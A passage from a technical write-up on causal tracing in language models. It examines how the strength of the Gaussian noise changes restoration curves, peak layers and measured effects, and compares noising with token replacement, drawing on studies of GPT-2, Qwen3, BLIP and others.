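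Dropping facts with small gaps, as the Qwen3 study does with its 0.5 cut-off, is cleaner, but the result then describes only facts whose recall the noise can damage. The cut-off also has to be applied at the noise scale in use, because facts that pass at k = 3 may have gaps near zero at k = 1.

The other remedy is to average first and then divide. In the three-fact example, dividing the total restoration of 2.1 by the total gap of 9.1 gives 0.23, close to the 0.2 of the two damaged facts. The same calculation gives stable results on the Qwen3 sweep. Restoring the contribution of a single expert in layer 44 raised the mean logit difference by 0.098 at k = 1 and by 0.478 at k = 4, nearly five times as much, but dividing by the mean drop gives effects of 7.8%, 8.3%, 8.1% and 8.0% at the four noise scales.

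So this expert's raw effect depends heavily on the noise, but its share of the damage hardly changes. The estimate at k = 1 is much less precise, though. The 95% confidence interval for the restoration effect is 3% to 13% of the mean drop at k = 1, compared with 6% to 10% at k = 3. Neither interval includes uncertainty in the drop itself. With noise as weak as k = 1, an experimenter would need many more facts to tell a layer that restores 8% of the answer from one that restores 5%.

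## Does the layer of peak restoration move when the noise changes?

The Qwen3 expert restored about 8% of the damage at every noise scale, but a different layer might have had the largest effect at some of those scales. Noise could separately change the height, width and peak layer of a restoration curve. Height is the largest restoration effect at any layer, in raw units or as a share of the total effect, and the peak layer is where that effect occurs. Width is the number of layers over which the curve stays high, for example above half its maximum. If noise doubled every value on the curve, only the height would change. If it halved the effects below layer 12 and left the others unchanged, a curve that peaked at layer 15 would become narrower but still peak at layer 15.

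The peak layer matters most for claims about where a model recalls facts. Meng and colleagues chose layer 18 of GPT-2 XL for their editing method, which rewrites the weights of one MLP layer to insert a new fact, partly because causal tracing found that the MLP effect was centred there. They also conjecture that any middle MLP layer could store a given fact equally well. A shift of two or three layers would therefore barely weaken their account, but a shift to layer 5 or layer 35 would contradict it.

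The location of the peak depends on which layers are searched. When Zhang and Nanda restored MLP outputs in GPT-2 XL, they saw large effects in the first three layers but disregarded them, because the first MLP strongly influences GPT-2's output on any task. A search over all layers could return layer 1 at one noise scale and layer 16 at another, even if the curve kept its shape in the middle layers.

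Researchers have measured restoration height at several noise scales, but only at one chosen site in one language model. No one appears to have published a sweep that finds the peak layer separately at each scale or measures how the peak's width changes.

### The Qwen3 check kept the layer fixed

The most direct evidence comes from *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*. The researchers first took 128 facts and added noise at k = 3. They then restored the MLP output at the last prompt token to its clean value in each of the model's 48 layers, one layer at a time. Restoring layer 44 raised the logit difference most. Among the experts in that layer that the model used on at least half of the facts, they selected expert 69, which had the largest mean effect.

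The noise check used 128 other facts, kept layer 44 and expert 69 fixed, and changed only the noise scale. The restoration effect here is the rise in logit difference from restoring that expert's contribution.

| Noise multiplier k | Mean restoration effect | 95% confidence interval | Facts with a positive effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.098 | 0.040 to 0.165 | 43% |
| 2 | 0.406 | 0.280 to 0.546 | 55% |
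| 3 | 0.459 | 0.339 to 0.587 | 66% |
| 4 | 0.478 | 0.356 to 0.605 | 67% |

The effect holds at all four scales, since every interval excludes zero. At k = 1, however, restoring the expert helped on fewer than half of the facts. On 13 of the 128 facts, the model didn't use expert 69 in the clean run, so restoration could at most remove what the expert had added in the corrupted run.

The study drew noise once per fact, using a random seed tied to that fact. If the check reused those seeds, the noise for each fact had the same direction at all four scales and differed only in magnitude. That would make the comparison between scales cleaner, but each fact would have been tested with only one noise direction.

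We can't tell from this table whether layer 42 overtook layer 44 at k = 1, because the researchers didn't repeat the search over layers. At k = 3, on the 128 validation facts, restoring layer 44 raised the logit difference by 0.901, and restoring layer 42, the runner-up, raised it by 0.592. Layer 42's effect would have to grow by about half relative to layer 44's to overtake it, and a modest change in noise probably wouldn't cause that.

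The same paper traced Mixtral-8x7B, another mixture-of-experts model, and its peak is much less certain. The search on the first 128 facts picked layer 19, but on the validation facts layer 21 was slightly higher than layer 19, at 0.496 against 0.457. So the peak moved by two layers when the noise scale stayed at k = 3 and only the facts (and their noise draws) changed. The confidence interval for layer 19 runs from 0.331 to 0.579, about six times as wide as the difference between the two layers' values. A two-layer shift in a noise sweep of Mixtral would be hard to distinguish from this sampling error.

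The researchers searched for the layer again after relaxing their admission rules. They lowered the required drop in logit difference under noise from 0.5 to 0.25 and doubled the sample to 512 facts per model. They again chose layer 44 in Qwen3 and layer 19 in Mixtral. This shows that the choice holds for a broader set of facts, including some that noise damages less, but the noise was still at k = 3.

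These results all concern the last token of the prompt, where the model forms its answer and where no noise was added to the embedding. The early site in GPT-2 XL is at the last subject token, which receives the noise directly, so the Qwen3 check can't show whether the early site would stay in place.

### Curves under other kinds of noise

The nearest evidence for the early site comes from Meng and colleagues, who tried uniform and covariance-matched noise in GPT-2 XL. They plotted restoration effects for full states, MLP windows and attention windows under each kind of noise, and they describe their method as robust to the choice of noise. They don't give the peak layers.

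The uniform noise is roughly equivalent to k = 1.7, so this in effect compares two noise strengths over the whole curve. Listing the best layer and its uncertainty for each kind of noise would easily turn it into a test of the peak layer. The covariance-matched noise is less useful for this, because it changes the direction of the noise as well as its strength. Neither kind is stronger than the convention, so the comparison doesn't cover k = 5.

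The 95% confidence intervals on their main curves separate the peaks from the low parts, but separating layer 15 from layer 13 or 17 would take a more precise test. The peak also moves with what the experimenter restores, even at a fixed noise scale: it was at layer 15 for full states and centred on layer 17 for ten-layer MLP windows. A fair comparison of noise scales therefore has to restore the same thing each time.

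Window restoration also limits what a sweep could detect. If only one MLP layer mattered, every ten-layer window containing it would show its effect, so the curve would have a plateau ten layers wide. If stronger noise narrowed the underlying peak from four layers to two, the window curve would barely change.

In *Towards Vision-Language Mechanistic Interpretability*, Palit, Pandey and colleagues (2023) adapted causal tracing to BLIP, a model that answers questions about images, and restored states across a wide range of noise scales. They corrupted the image by multiplying the embeddings of its 577 patches by random numbers with mean 1 and standard deviation ν. They then restored clean states one at a time in the 12 layers that process the question and the 12 layers that produce the answer. If each coordinate gets its own random multiplier, the change to an embedding is about ν times as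 long as the embedding, so ν is roughly comparable to k.

In one study, researchers varied the noise level ν from 0.1 to 30 on 200 questions, with ten runs of each. The normalised restoration effect fell as ν rose, changed little at very high values, and was negative at a few settings. They chose ν = 5 because very weak noise makes restoration trivial and very strong noise makes it impossible.

But this sweep measured an average over all layers and tokens. If the peak moved from layer 3 to layer 11 and kept its height, the average would stay the same. Palit and colleagues mapped individual layers only at ν = 5, where the last layer of the question encoder and the last three layers of the answer decoder had the largest effects. They call the role of the noise factor unclear and ask why the effect didn't change steadily with ν.

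Venhoff and colleagues tested ten noise multipliers in language models, but they measured the damage in the corrupted run rather than restoration at each layer, so their results don't show whether the peak moves.

### How noise could reshape the full-state curve

Restoring the full state at the last subject token removes all the noise at that token, whether k is 1 or 5. The noise scale can still matter because the other subject tokens remain corrupted, and when the restored layer is low, attention in the layers above it mixes their noise back in.

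Stronger noise dominates a token's vector for more layers, so the noisy tokens should keep corrupting the restored state for longer. Restorations in low layers would lose more of their effect than those in middle layers, which would narrow the curve from the low-layer side and might move its peak to a higher layer.

At the upper end, restoration loses its effect because "downtown" has already collected the damaged information. More noise should add little to that damage once the subject is unreadable, as it mostly was in Qwen3 by k = 3. We therefore expect any change between k = 3 and k = 5 to appear mainly in the lower half of the curve. Between k = 1 and k = 3, both ends could change.

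When the subject is a single token, restoring its embedding removes all of the noise in the prompt, so the corrupted run becomes identical to the clean run and the answer's probability fully recovers at any k. The curve for full states then starts at its maximum in the lowest layer and need not peak in the middle layers. The noise scale can change only how quickly the curve falls. An average over facts therefore depends on the mix of subject lengths, and a sweep would be easier to interpret if it grouped facts by the number of subject tokens.

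*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) provides some evidence that noise left at other positions weakens early restorations. It studies trigger tokens that switch a model's output into French. The researchers either added Gaussian noise or replaced the trigger with neutral words, then restored residual-stream states at five layers, using 30 prompts with five random seeds each. The two corruptions gave similar results at late layers, but at early layers restoration recovered much less under Gaussian noise.

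Their explanation is that the noise destroys the trigger tokens so thoroughly that attention heads in layers 4 to 7, which combine those tokens, receive incoherent inputs even after the experimenter restores a clean state at one position. This fits the argument above, but the experiment compares noise with words, not weak noise with strong noise, and five layers are too few to locate a peak.

The BLIP result may have a similar cause. Palit and colleagues suggest that the image may not matter until the last layers, or that the last layers override earlier ones. A simpler possibility is that the question encoder keeps receiving input from the noisy image after a state is restored. A clean state restored in layer 3 then passes through eight more layers that mix the noise back in, while a state restored in the last layer passes through none. If so, weaker noise should raise the effects in the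 earlier layers, and their curve would be wider at ν = 1 than at ν = 5.

### A restored MLP output has to compete with the noise

Restoring an MLP output replaces only what that MLP adds to the residual stream. The noise from the embeddings stays in the stream, and the clean output is added to it.

A simplified calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that the clean embedding and the MLP output both have length 1, that the noise has length k, and that all three are roughly perpendicular. The stream then has length √(1 + k² + 1), and the output's share of it is

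$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2+k^2}}$$

This share is also the cosine of the angle between the output and the whole stream. It matters because the next block normalises the stream, so a longer noise vector makes the clean output a smaller part of the block's input. If the ten outputs from a ten-layer window are perpendicular and each has length 1, their sum has length √10.

| Noise multiplier k | Share for one restored output | Share for ten restored outputs |
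|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.19 | 0.53 |

Restoring the full state removes the noise at that token, so the share returns to its k = 0 value of 0.71 however strong the noise was. Between k = 1 and k = 5, the share falls by two thirds when a single MLP output is restored and by about two fifths when a ten-layer window is restored. As the noise grows, the effect of a single MLP should therefore shrink relative to that of a full state, and the effect of a window should shrink more slowly.

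The prediction is about the proportion of the damage that restoration repairs. The raw effect of restoring a single MLP could still rise between k = 1 and k = 3, because there is more damage to repair at k = 3.

This may help explain why Meng and colleagues found negligible effects for most single MLP layers at k = 3 and turned to windows of layers. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* also uses windows at k = 3 because restoring a single layer has little effect. But the same result would occur if many layers each contributed a little, which is the explanation Meng and colleagues gave. Tracing single layers at k = 1.5 and k = 3, and comparing each effect with the full-state effect at the same scale, would help distinguish the two explanations.

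The calculation relies on simple geometry, and no experiment has tested it. Its biggest weakness is that it leaves out the other layers. The stream grows as layers add to it, so by the middle of the model the noise may be a much smaller part of the total. If everything in the stream except the noise had length 5, the share of one output of length 1 would be 0.20 at k = 1, 0.17 at k = 3 and 0.14 at k = 5. The share would fall by about 28% from k = 1 to k = 5, compared with 67% in the simple version.

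If the stream grows like this, dilution is worst in the lowest layers. Stronger noise would then lower the single-MLP restoration curve most in those layers and could move its peak to a higher layer. An MLP output with an unusually large norm would be diluted less. The first MLP in GPT-2 might be an example, given its large influence on the model's output, but that depends on the norm of its own output.

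Some layers may also pull a disturbed state back towards a normal one, as work on activation plateaus suggests, which would remove part of the noise before the restored output is added. Noise could also do harm that the share doesn't capture. The final token gets information from the subject token through attention, and noise may change how strongly it attends there. If it no longer attends to the subject token, restoring a clean MLP output there does little.

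A share of 0.30 also doesn't mean 30% of the effect. Later blocks respond to particular directions, and they may still respond to a direction that random noise barely changes, even when the share is small. Near a neuron's threshold, a slightly smaller share could remove the response entirely.

In the Qwen3 experiment, the researchers restored the expert at the last token of the prompt. Noise reaches that token only through attention to the noisy subject tokens, so the constant 8% isn't evidence against dilution. Testing for dilution would require restoring MLP outputs at the subject tokens.

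### Probability distorts height, and averaging can move the peak

The choice of measure can change a curve even when the noise leaves the underlying effects unchanged. The log-odds of an answer is the logarithm of the ratio between its probability and the probability of everything else. If restoring a state raises only the correct answer's logit, the log-odds rises by the same amount. A gain of 2 in log-odds raises a probability of 8% to about 39%, but 0.05% only to about 0.4%. Measured in probability, the restoration effect is 31 percentage points in the first case and 0.3 in the second, a nearly hundredfold difference for the same increase in the logit.

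Stronger noise lowers the starting probability, so it can flatten a curve measured in probability without making any state less important. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* tested the Space Needle prompt on six Pythia models, and only the 12-billion-parameter model gave a usable result. The smaller models gave "Seattle" a negligible probability even in the clean run, so their curves had almost no height at any layer.

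For a single prompt and noise draw, this distortion can't change which layer has the largest restoration effect, because all the layers start from the same corrupted probability and a larger gain in log-odds always gives a larger gain in probability. It can change the width of the peak, though. Suppose that restoring the best layer raises the log-odds by 2 and restoring a neighbouring layer raises them by 1.

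| Probability in the corrupted run | After a gain of 1 | After a gain of 2 | Neighbour's effect as a share of the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73% | 88% | 61% |
| 8% | 19% | 39% | 36% |
| 0.05% | 0.14% | 0.37% | 27% |

If width means the number of layers above half the maximum, the neighbouring layer is included at a starting probability of 50% but not at 8%. So the curve appears to narrow as the noise gets stronger, although the gains in log-odds are the same.

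Averaging over prompts can also move the peak. Suppose that, at two noise levels, restoring layer 15 raises fact A's log-odds by 2 and fact B's by 1, while restoring layer 20 does the reverse. If the weaker noise gives A a corrupted probability of 8% and B one of 50%, the mean gain in probability is 27.1 points at layer 15 and 24.6 at layer 20, so the average curve peaks at layer 15. If the stronger noise lowers A to 0.05% and B to 8%, the mean gains become 5.7 points at layer 15 and 15.6 at layer 20, so the peak moves to layer 20.

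Neither fact's own peak has moved, but fact A has lost almost all of its weight in the average because its starting probability is now close to zero. If we average the gains in log-odds instead, the two layers tie at 1.5 under both noise scales.

Individual facts in GPT-2 XL peak at different layers, so real data meet the main condition for this problem. Its size depends on whether facts that peak early lose their probability at different noise scales from facts that peak late. That could happen if, for example, one kind of relation is both more sensitive to noise and resolved in lower layers. Publishing the curve for each fact, or at least each relation, would show whether it does.

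Logit difference doesn't have this saturation, but it can peak at a different layer from probability even on one prompt, because it also rises when the wrong answer's logit falls. For expert 69 at k = 3 in the Qwen3 study, the mean rise in logit difference was 0.463, of which 0.394 came from a rise in the correct answer's logit and 0.069 from a fall in the wrong answer's. The correct answer's probability rose in about two thirds of the facts, but it never became the model's top prediction. The choice of measure has little effect on the direction of the result here, but a layer that mainly suppressed the wrong answer would look important by logit difference and unimportant by probability.

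The same caution applies when comparing peak heights between models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* found the peak in the same location across models but consistently weaker in masked diffusion models, which fill in hidden words and don't have to write from left to right. The paper interprets this as more distributed recall. But it measured effects in probability at a single noise scale, so the weaker peak could also come from a lower starting probability in the corrupted run. Comparing facts with similar corrupted probabilities would remove that explanation.

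Zhang and Nanda restored windows of five MLP layers in GPT-2 XL, using 145 pairs of prompts. With noise at k = 3, they found a clear peak near layer 16 whether they measured by probability or by logit difference, although it was two to five times as high as under token replacement. They didn't repeat the comparison at other noise scales, where the corrupted probabilities would be different.

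## Does the noise push the model into states it never met in training?

Zhang and Nanda's taller peak under noise could mean that noise does more than hide the subject. In training, the first layer receives only the embeddings of real tokens, about 50,000 of them in GPT-2, and a noised embedding matches none of them. The layers above then process inputs they never received in training. If this disrupts the model in some general way, restoring a clean state may raise the probability of "Seattle" partly by undoing that disruption. The restoration curve would then show where the model recovers as well as where it stores the fact.

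Noised embeddings match no token at any noise level, so that can't be the whole problem. Neither an embedding at k = 0.01 nor one at k = 3 appeared in training, but the model would almost certainly answer as usual at k = 0.01, because models are robust to small disturbances. The objection holds only if the noise is strong enough that later layers no longer process the vector as a slightly altered "Need".

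A general repair also can't produce "Seattle" on its own. The answer has to come from either the restored state or traces of the subject that survive in the noised embeddings. The full state of "le" at layer 15 already represents the landmark, so a large rise after restoring it probably does reflect information about the Space Needle. An MLP output, however, might carry only a generic signal, such as that the token ends a place name, which could help later layers read the remaining traces. The objection is therefore a bigger problem for Meng and colleagues' claim about MLPs than for the early site for full states.

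### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson distinguish two ways in which replacing an internal value can hurt a model's performance. Deletion removes information the model needed. Spoofing inserts information that was never in the input. The model may then treat the prompt as a different prompt, or it may receive contradictory signals and respond in a way it never did to any training input.

They also divide methods by how much each can delete. In a total ablation, the replacement value is independent of the input, so no information about the original remains at that point, whereas in a partial ablation the replacement still depends on the input. The table applies these definitions to three ways of corrupting "The Space Needle".

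| Corruption | Does the new value depend on the original subject? | Class | What it probably inserts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise added to the embeddings | Yes, the embedding is still part of the sum | Partial | Signals that fit no subject |
| Noise in place of the embeddings | No | Total | Signals that fit no subject |
| Another landmark with the same number of tokens | Yes, through its kind and length | Partial | A coherent but different subject |

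Token replacement deliberately inserts false information, and the experimenter knows what that information is. Gaussian noising deletes part of the subject and inserts something unknown. It can occasionally produce the first form of spoofing too, when a random noise sample pushes the model towards Los Angeles.

For total ablations, Li and Janson can separate the damage caused by deleting information from the damage caused by spoofing, or inserting false signals. They find the constant value that does the least damage and attribute any extra damage from another total ablation method to spoofing. On one task, spoofing accounted for most of the damage from the common methods. This subtraction doesn't work for noise added to an embedding, because weak noise deletes so little that it may do less damage than the best constant while still inserting false signals. We therefore can't use it to divide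 a drop of 18.6 points in GPT-2 XL into damage from deletion and damage from spoofing.

### Noise on one name in an indirect-object sentence

The main evidence that noise disrupts a model's workings comes from Zhang and Nanda, who used the indirect-object task. A prompt names two people and then repeats one of the names, as in "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". The correct next word is Mary, the name that appears only once. GPT-2 small usually gets this right, and earlier research had identified the attention heads responsible.

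Duplicate-token heads detect that the second "John" repeats an earlier name. S-Inhibition heads (S stands for the repeated subject) pass this information to the last token and steer the name-mover heads away from "John". The name-mover heads then attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

Zhang and Nanda corrupted only the second "John", either by adding noise at k = 3 to its embedding or by replacing it with "Mary", which gives an ordinary sentence whose answer is "John". They averaged the results over 500 prompts.

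In the clean run, the name movers gave "Mary" an average of 0.58 of their attention. Under replacement, the two names traded places but the pattern otherwise stayed the same. Under noise, the heads gave 0.26 to "Mary" and 0.21 to "John". Zhang and Nanda conclude that noise removes the relevant information and also disrupts how the name movers work.

Uncertainty alone could produce the same split, though. With the second name hidden, the prompt is roughly "When John and Mary went to the office, someone gave a book to", and either name could follow. A useful comparison would be to replace the second "John" with "Alice", which also removes the repetition but leaves a normal sentence. If the name movers divided their attention there as well, the 0.26 and 0.21 would result from the deletion and would not be evidence of a breakdown.

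Their second test is harder to explain this way. They kept the corrupted prompt but restored the S-Inhibition heads to their clean values, which puts back the signal against John. The normalised logit difference recovered fully under replacement (1.04) but only to 0.49 under noise. The name movers' attention also returned almost to normal under replacement but not under noise.

The raw logit differences probably differ by about as much as the scores do. Let L be the clean logit difference. Replacement turns the sentence into its mirror image, so the corrupted value should be about −L, and a score of 1.04 corresponds to a logit difference of about 1.08L. If noise leaves the two names about level, the corrupted value is near zero, and a score of 0.49 corresponds to about 0.49L, which still favors Mary.

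The restored signal was enough under replacement, even though the second name then pointed to the opposite answer, but not under noise, although the noised token pointed to no particular answer. Zhang and Nanda suspect that more corrupted information reaches the name movers by other routes, which would be spoofing in Li and Janson's sense, but they didn't trace those routes.

The third anomaly concerns head 0.10, which is head 10 in layer 0, the first layer. Earlier work found that this duplicate-token head helps with the task. Under noise, however, restoring its clean output lowered the score. The drop was large enough for Zhang and Nanda to flag the head as harmful when they measured by probability or KL divergence, and it was smaller with logit difference. Nothing similar happened under replacement. On clean prompts the head attends from the second "John" to the first, and under noise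 this pattern largely disappears, probably because a head in the first layer reads the noised embedding directly. That explains why the head stops working in the corrupted run, but not why restoring its clean output lowers the score.

These anomalies changed the list of important heads less than one might expect. Zhang and Nanda flagged any head whose effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. Measured by logit difference, noise flagged all seven heads that replacement flagged, plus head 3.0, a duplicate-token head. Measured by probability, noise missed two helpful heads that replacement found, but it caught head 11.10, a known harmful head that replacement missed. Replacement left the right name with a probability of only 0.03, so a harmful head could reduce it very little, while noise left it at 0.13. Every head that either method flagged on this task was part of the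 known circuit.

The choice of token also matters. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the first "John" and "Mary" instead and left the second "John" clean, noise and replacement identified the same five heads by logit difference and the same three by KL divergence. By probability, noise found all three name movers and replacement found one. So noise at k = 3 on these two tokens did not visibly distort the result. All five heads are within layers 9 to 11 of a 12-layer model, whereas the problem with corrupting the second "John" involved a head in layer 0 and signals from the middle layers.

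### Two tasks with noisier results

In the greater-than task, GPT-2 small completes a prompt such as "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17" with a two-digit number above 45. Zhang and Nanda either added noise to "45" or replaced it with "01", and averaged the results over 300 prompts. Earlier studies of the task had identified attention heads 6.9, 7.10, 8.11 and 9.1.

Measured by logit difference, replacement flagged those four heads and one other. Noise flagged eight heads, including only two of the four, 7.10 and 9.1. Three of the eight had negative effects, but one of these, head 6.1, appeared helpful when Zhang and Nanda measured by probability or KL divergence. Noise never flagged 8.11.

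They describe the overlap between noise and replacement as little more than heads 7.10 and 9.1, but their own lists show somewhat more. Both methods also flagged 10.4 by logit difference and 6.9 by KL divergence. The noise results are messier than the replacement results but still related to them. Weak corruption could also explain part of the mess. With "45" hidden, the model can still produce plausible later years, and a small total effect makes normalised scores unstable whether or not the model has broken down.

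The docstring task uses a much smaller model, with four attention layers and no MLPs. Each prompt is a Python function followed by the start of its documentation, and the model must name the next parameter. Zhang and Nanda corrupted that name where it appears in the function's definition and restored each head at each token position, across 200 prompts.

Measured by logit difference, replacement flagged seven combinations of head and position, and noise flagged fourteen, including four with negative effects. Measured by probability, both methods flagged only heads 3.0 and 3.6 at the last token. Earlier work had found that these two heads move the answer into place. Every combination of corruption and measure picked them out, although noise also added many weaker candidates when measured by logit difference.

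### From one name to a whole subject

Zhang and Nanda call their evidence "tentative" and say they aren't claiming that the results from noise are illusory. Noise also doesn't always give the taller peak. On addition and subtraction in GPT-J, replacement concentrated the effect up to four times more sharply.

The indirect-object results may not carry over to factual recall. They come from GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, a quarter of the number in GPT-2 XL. The indirect-object task depends on the model recognising that two tokens are the same name, so noise on one of them immediately disrupts the task. Recalling where the Space Needle stands requires no such match. The indirect-object tests also restored attention heads, while the disputed claim about facts concerns MLPs.

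However, causal tracing adds noise to every token of the subject, so more of the information that attention collects is abnormal, even after the experimenter restores one token's state. If anything, this should make the failure seen with the S-Inhibition heads more likely in factual recall. We can't tell which of these differences matters most without repeating the tests on facts.

Meng and colleagues' check with covariance-matched noise is somewhat reassuring, because the early site evidently doesn't depend on vectors three times their normal length. But a real embedding plus matched noise still doesn't correspond to any token, so the check rules out only one kind of abnormality.

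### Later work on larger models

*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* reports the closest later comparison, in a model with 8 billion parameters. The noise completely replaced the trigger's embeddings and had a standard deviation of one σ, so the resulting vectors were of about normal length. Restoring the clean state at layer 3 recovered 1% of the effect under this noise and 47% with neutral words instead. At layers 7, 15 and 31, the results for the two corruptions were within about 3 percentage points of each other.

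This supports the objection for early layers and weakens it for later ones. It also shows that noise can interfere with restoration without being unusually long. However, the task used a planted trigger, and the restored state was at the last token. In factual recall, the equivalent of these early layers would be the layers where attention gathers the subject's tokens together.

In the reverse experiment, damaged states were copied into the clean run. States damaged by noise pushed the output further from French than the fully corrupted run did, at every layer, while states from neutral-word runs removed about 95% of the effect. A state that does more damage than the fully corrupted run is a good sign of spoofing, because deletion alone should not push the output past the corrupted baseline.

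Their medians show a narrower gap between clean and corrupted runs under noise than under neutral words, contrary to their suggestion that degenerate output under noise artificially widens it. The median corrupted logit difference between French and English was −0.9 under noise and −2.4 under neutral words. Noise also gave a much wider spread from run to run, which may be the more serious problem for anyone using few draws.

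An unnatural state isn't necessarily a misleading one. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, separate harmless departures from what they call pernicious ones. If a later layer multiplies a state $h$ by a weight matrix $W$, and the departure $v$ satisfies $Wv = 0$, then

$$W(h+v) = Wh + Wv = Wh$$

and the layer's output doesn't change. A departure is pernicious if it activates a pathway that the model doesn't use on natural inputs, particularly if that pathway happens to produce the expected answer. Spherical noise spreads over all 1,600 directions of a GPT-2 XL embedding, so some of it probably falls where later layers barely respond. The rest could be harmful.

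Grant and colleagues show that several common interventions move states off their natural distribution, though they didn't test noise. They prove that mixing coordinates from two natural states can give an unnatural one. For example, if natural states fill a circle of radius 1, then (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both natural, but taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. Restoring an MLP output creates a similar mixture, since the residual stream then contains one piece from the clean run and the rest from the corrupted run. Token replacement makes the inputs natural, but not the restored run.

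Distance from natural states is a poor guide to which departures from them are harmful. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways stayed inactive on every test prompt but could become active under an intervention, so Liu and Chen knew which interventions had succeeded through them. They then tested whether distance to the nearest natural state could identify those cases, using a score on which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Distance scored between 0.21 and 0.46 on a task about choosing "he" or "she", and it did not exceed 0.62 on any task. Successes through the wrong mechanism were often closer to natural states than genuine successes.

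Showing that noised subjects lie far from clean ones therefore wouldn't settle whether the restoration curve is wrong. Liu and Chen propose a downstream test that limits each later MLP neuron to the range it takes on natural prompts with the same output, then measures how much of the answer's margin disappears. In a causal-tracing run, this could show how much of the recovered "Seattle" depends on neurons firing outside their usual range. The test worked well when the planted pathways pushed single neurons out of range, but much less well when only the combination of neurons was unusual.

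They also applied the test to the original models, without planted pathways. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on out-of-range neurons. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did in one setting, where the researchers searched for a direction to patch after excluding the most natural candidates. The low figures suggest ordinary patching rarely triggers hidden pathways in the smaller models. But these interventions replaced or shifted internal states and never added noise to embeddings, so the figures can't be carried over to a subject noised at k = 3.

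### Does the damage grow with the noise?

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical reason to expect some growth. It compares restoring a state in the corrupted run with damaging the same state in the clean run. Suppose the logit difference is 5 in the clean run, 0 in the corrupted run, 2 when we restore the state and 1 when we damage it. Restoring the state has an effect of 2, while damaging it has an effect of 4. The difference of 2 is an interaction, meaning that the state's effect depends on the model's other states.

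The interaction between a patched state and everything that bypasses it is provably no larger than the product of three quantities: how far the state moves between the runs, how far everything that bypasses it moves, and how sharply the function computed by the later layers curves between the runs. In six attention heads of GPT-2 small, the interaction grew about linearly as the patched value moved away from the clean one. That experiment replaced words instead of adding noise. A larger k should move the model further from its clean run, which raises the upper limit on the interaction, though the interaction itself may not grow. A restoration effect measured far from the clean run may then be weaker evidence of the state's role in normal use.

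Layer normalisation limits this growth at the bottom of the model. Raising k from 3 to 5 rotates an idealised embedding only 7° further from its original direction there, but the change may be larger in deeper layers.

The measurements at several noise scales don't agree. The restoration effect that Palit and colleagues measured in BLIP fell, as we would expect if more of the damage became general breakdown, while the Qwen3 expert's share of the damage hardly changed. But the Qwen3 result comes from late layers at the last token, where noise and replacement have agreed best in other experiments, so it isn't strong evidence about the subject tokens.

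Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the effect of noise depends heavily on its scale. They credit Zhang and Nanda with finding that a model can recover the right answer if the noise is only slightly weaker than the convention, but Zhang and Nanda's paper describes experiments only at three standard deviations. The Qwen3 sweep gives the warning limited support, since k = 2 already caused most of the damage. Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer corrupted prompts, partly because these tend to push the model less far off-distribution than ablations do.

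Repeating the S-Inhibition test at several noise scales would be a more direct check. If recovery rose from 0.49 at k = 3 towards 1 at k = 1.5, and fell further at k = 5, the extra damage would depend on the strength of the noise, and weaker noise would avoid some of it. If recovery stayed near 0.49, the damage would more likely come from adding noise at all, and no choice of k would remove it.

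## What changes when the subject is replaced by another subject?

Token replacement avoids noised embeddings. The experimenter runs "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" as the clean prompt and "Kinkakuji Temple is in the city of" as the corrupted one, so the model predicts "Kyoto" in the corrupted run. Copying states from the clean run into the corrupted run shows which ones move the prediction back towards "Paris". Every embedding in the corrupted run belongs to a real token and the prompt is an ordinary sentence, so the first layer receives nothing unusual.

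### How to build a pair

The two prompts need the same number of tokens because restoration copies a state from a position in one prompt to the same position in the other. If the second subject were one token longer, the state of "Tower" would be copied to the token before "Temple". The words after the subject must express the same relation, since otherwise the experiment would also trace the difference between, say, "is in" and "was built by". The answers must differ, because otherwise replacing the subject would not damage the prediction that restoration is meant to repair.

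Zhang and Nanda drew their pairs from two collections of facts that Meng and colleagues had published. Four of the pairs are:

| Subjects | Relation | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower / Kinkakuji Temple | is in the city of | Paris / Kyoto |
| Honus Wagner / Don Shula | professionally plays the sport of | baseball / football |
| Wii MotionPlus / Chromebook Pixel | is developed by | Nintendo / Google |
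| Schreckhorn / Afghanistan | belongs to the continent of | Europe / Asia |

The matching can be loose. In the last pair, Schreckhorn is a mountain and Afghanistan is a country, so they share little beyond being places. The Eiffel Tower and Kinkakuji Temple are more alike, since both are famous buildings that tourists visit.

Subject replacement has no noise multiplier, but the choice of replacement subject plays a similar role. A replacement that resembles the original subject probably changes the model's internal states less than an unrelated one does. Two researchers who both report "token replacement" may therefore have corrupted the subject to quite different degrees.

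The constraints also reduce the number of usable examples. The published set has 145 pairs, whereas Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts with noise, which needs no partner. The model should also know both facts, because if it doesn't know the partner's answer, the corrupted run has no definite wrong answer. Zhang and Nanda recommend replacement whenever possible, and would consider noise when the tokens can't be aligned or no comparable subject exists.

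### The comparison on 145 pairs of facts

Zhang and Nanda used each pair in both directions, so the Eiffel Tower prompt served once as the clean prompt and once as the corrupted one. They ran the same facts with noise at k = 3 on all the subject tokens. For the logit difference under noise they borrowed the wrong answer from the partner prompt, so both methods compared "Paris" with "Kyoto". They tested three models:

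| Model | Mean probability of the correct answer, clean run | Mean logit difference, clean run |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 41.1% | 5.88 |
| GPT-2 XL | 49.0% | 6.85 |
| GPT-J | 50.1% | 7.36 |

GPT-2 XL assigns higher probabilities here than on the original 1,000 facts, where the mean was 27.0%, probably because the paired facts are better known.

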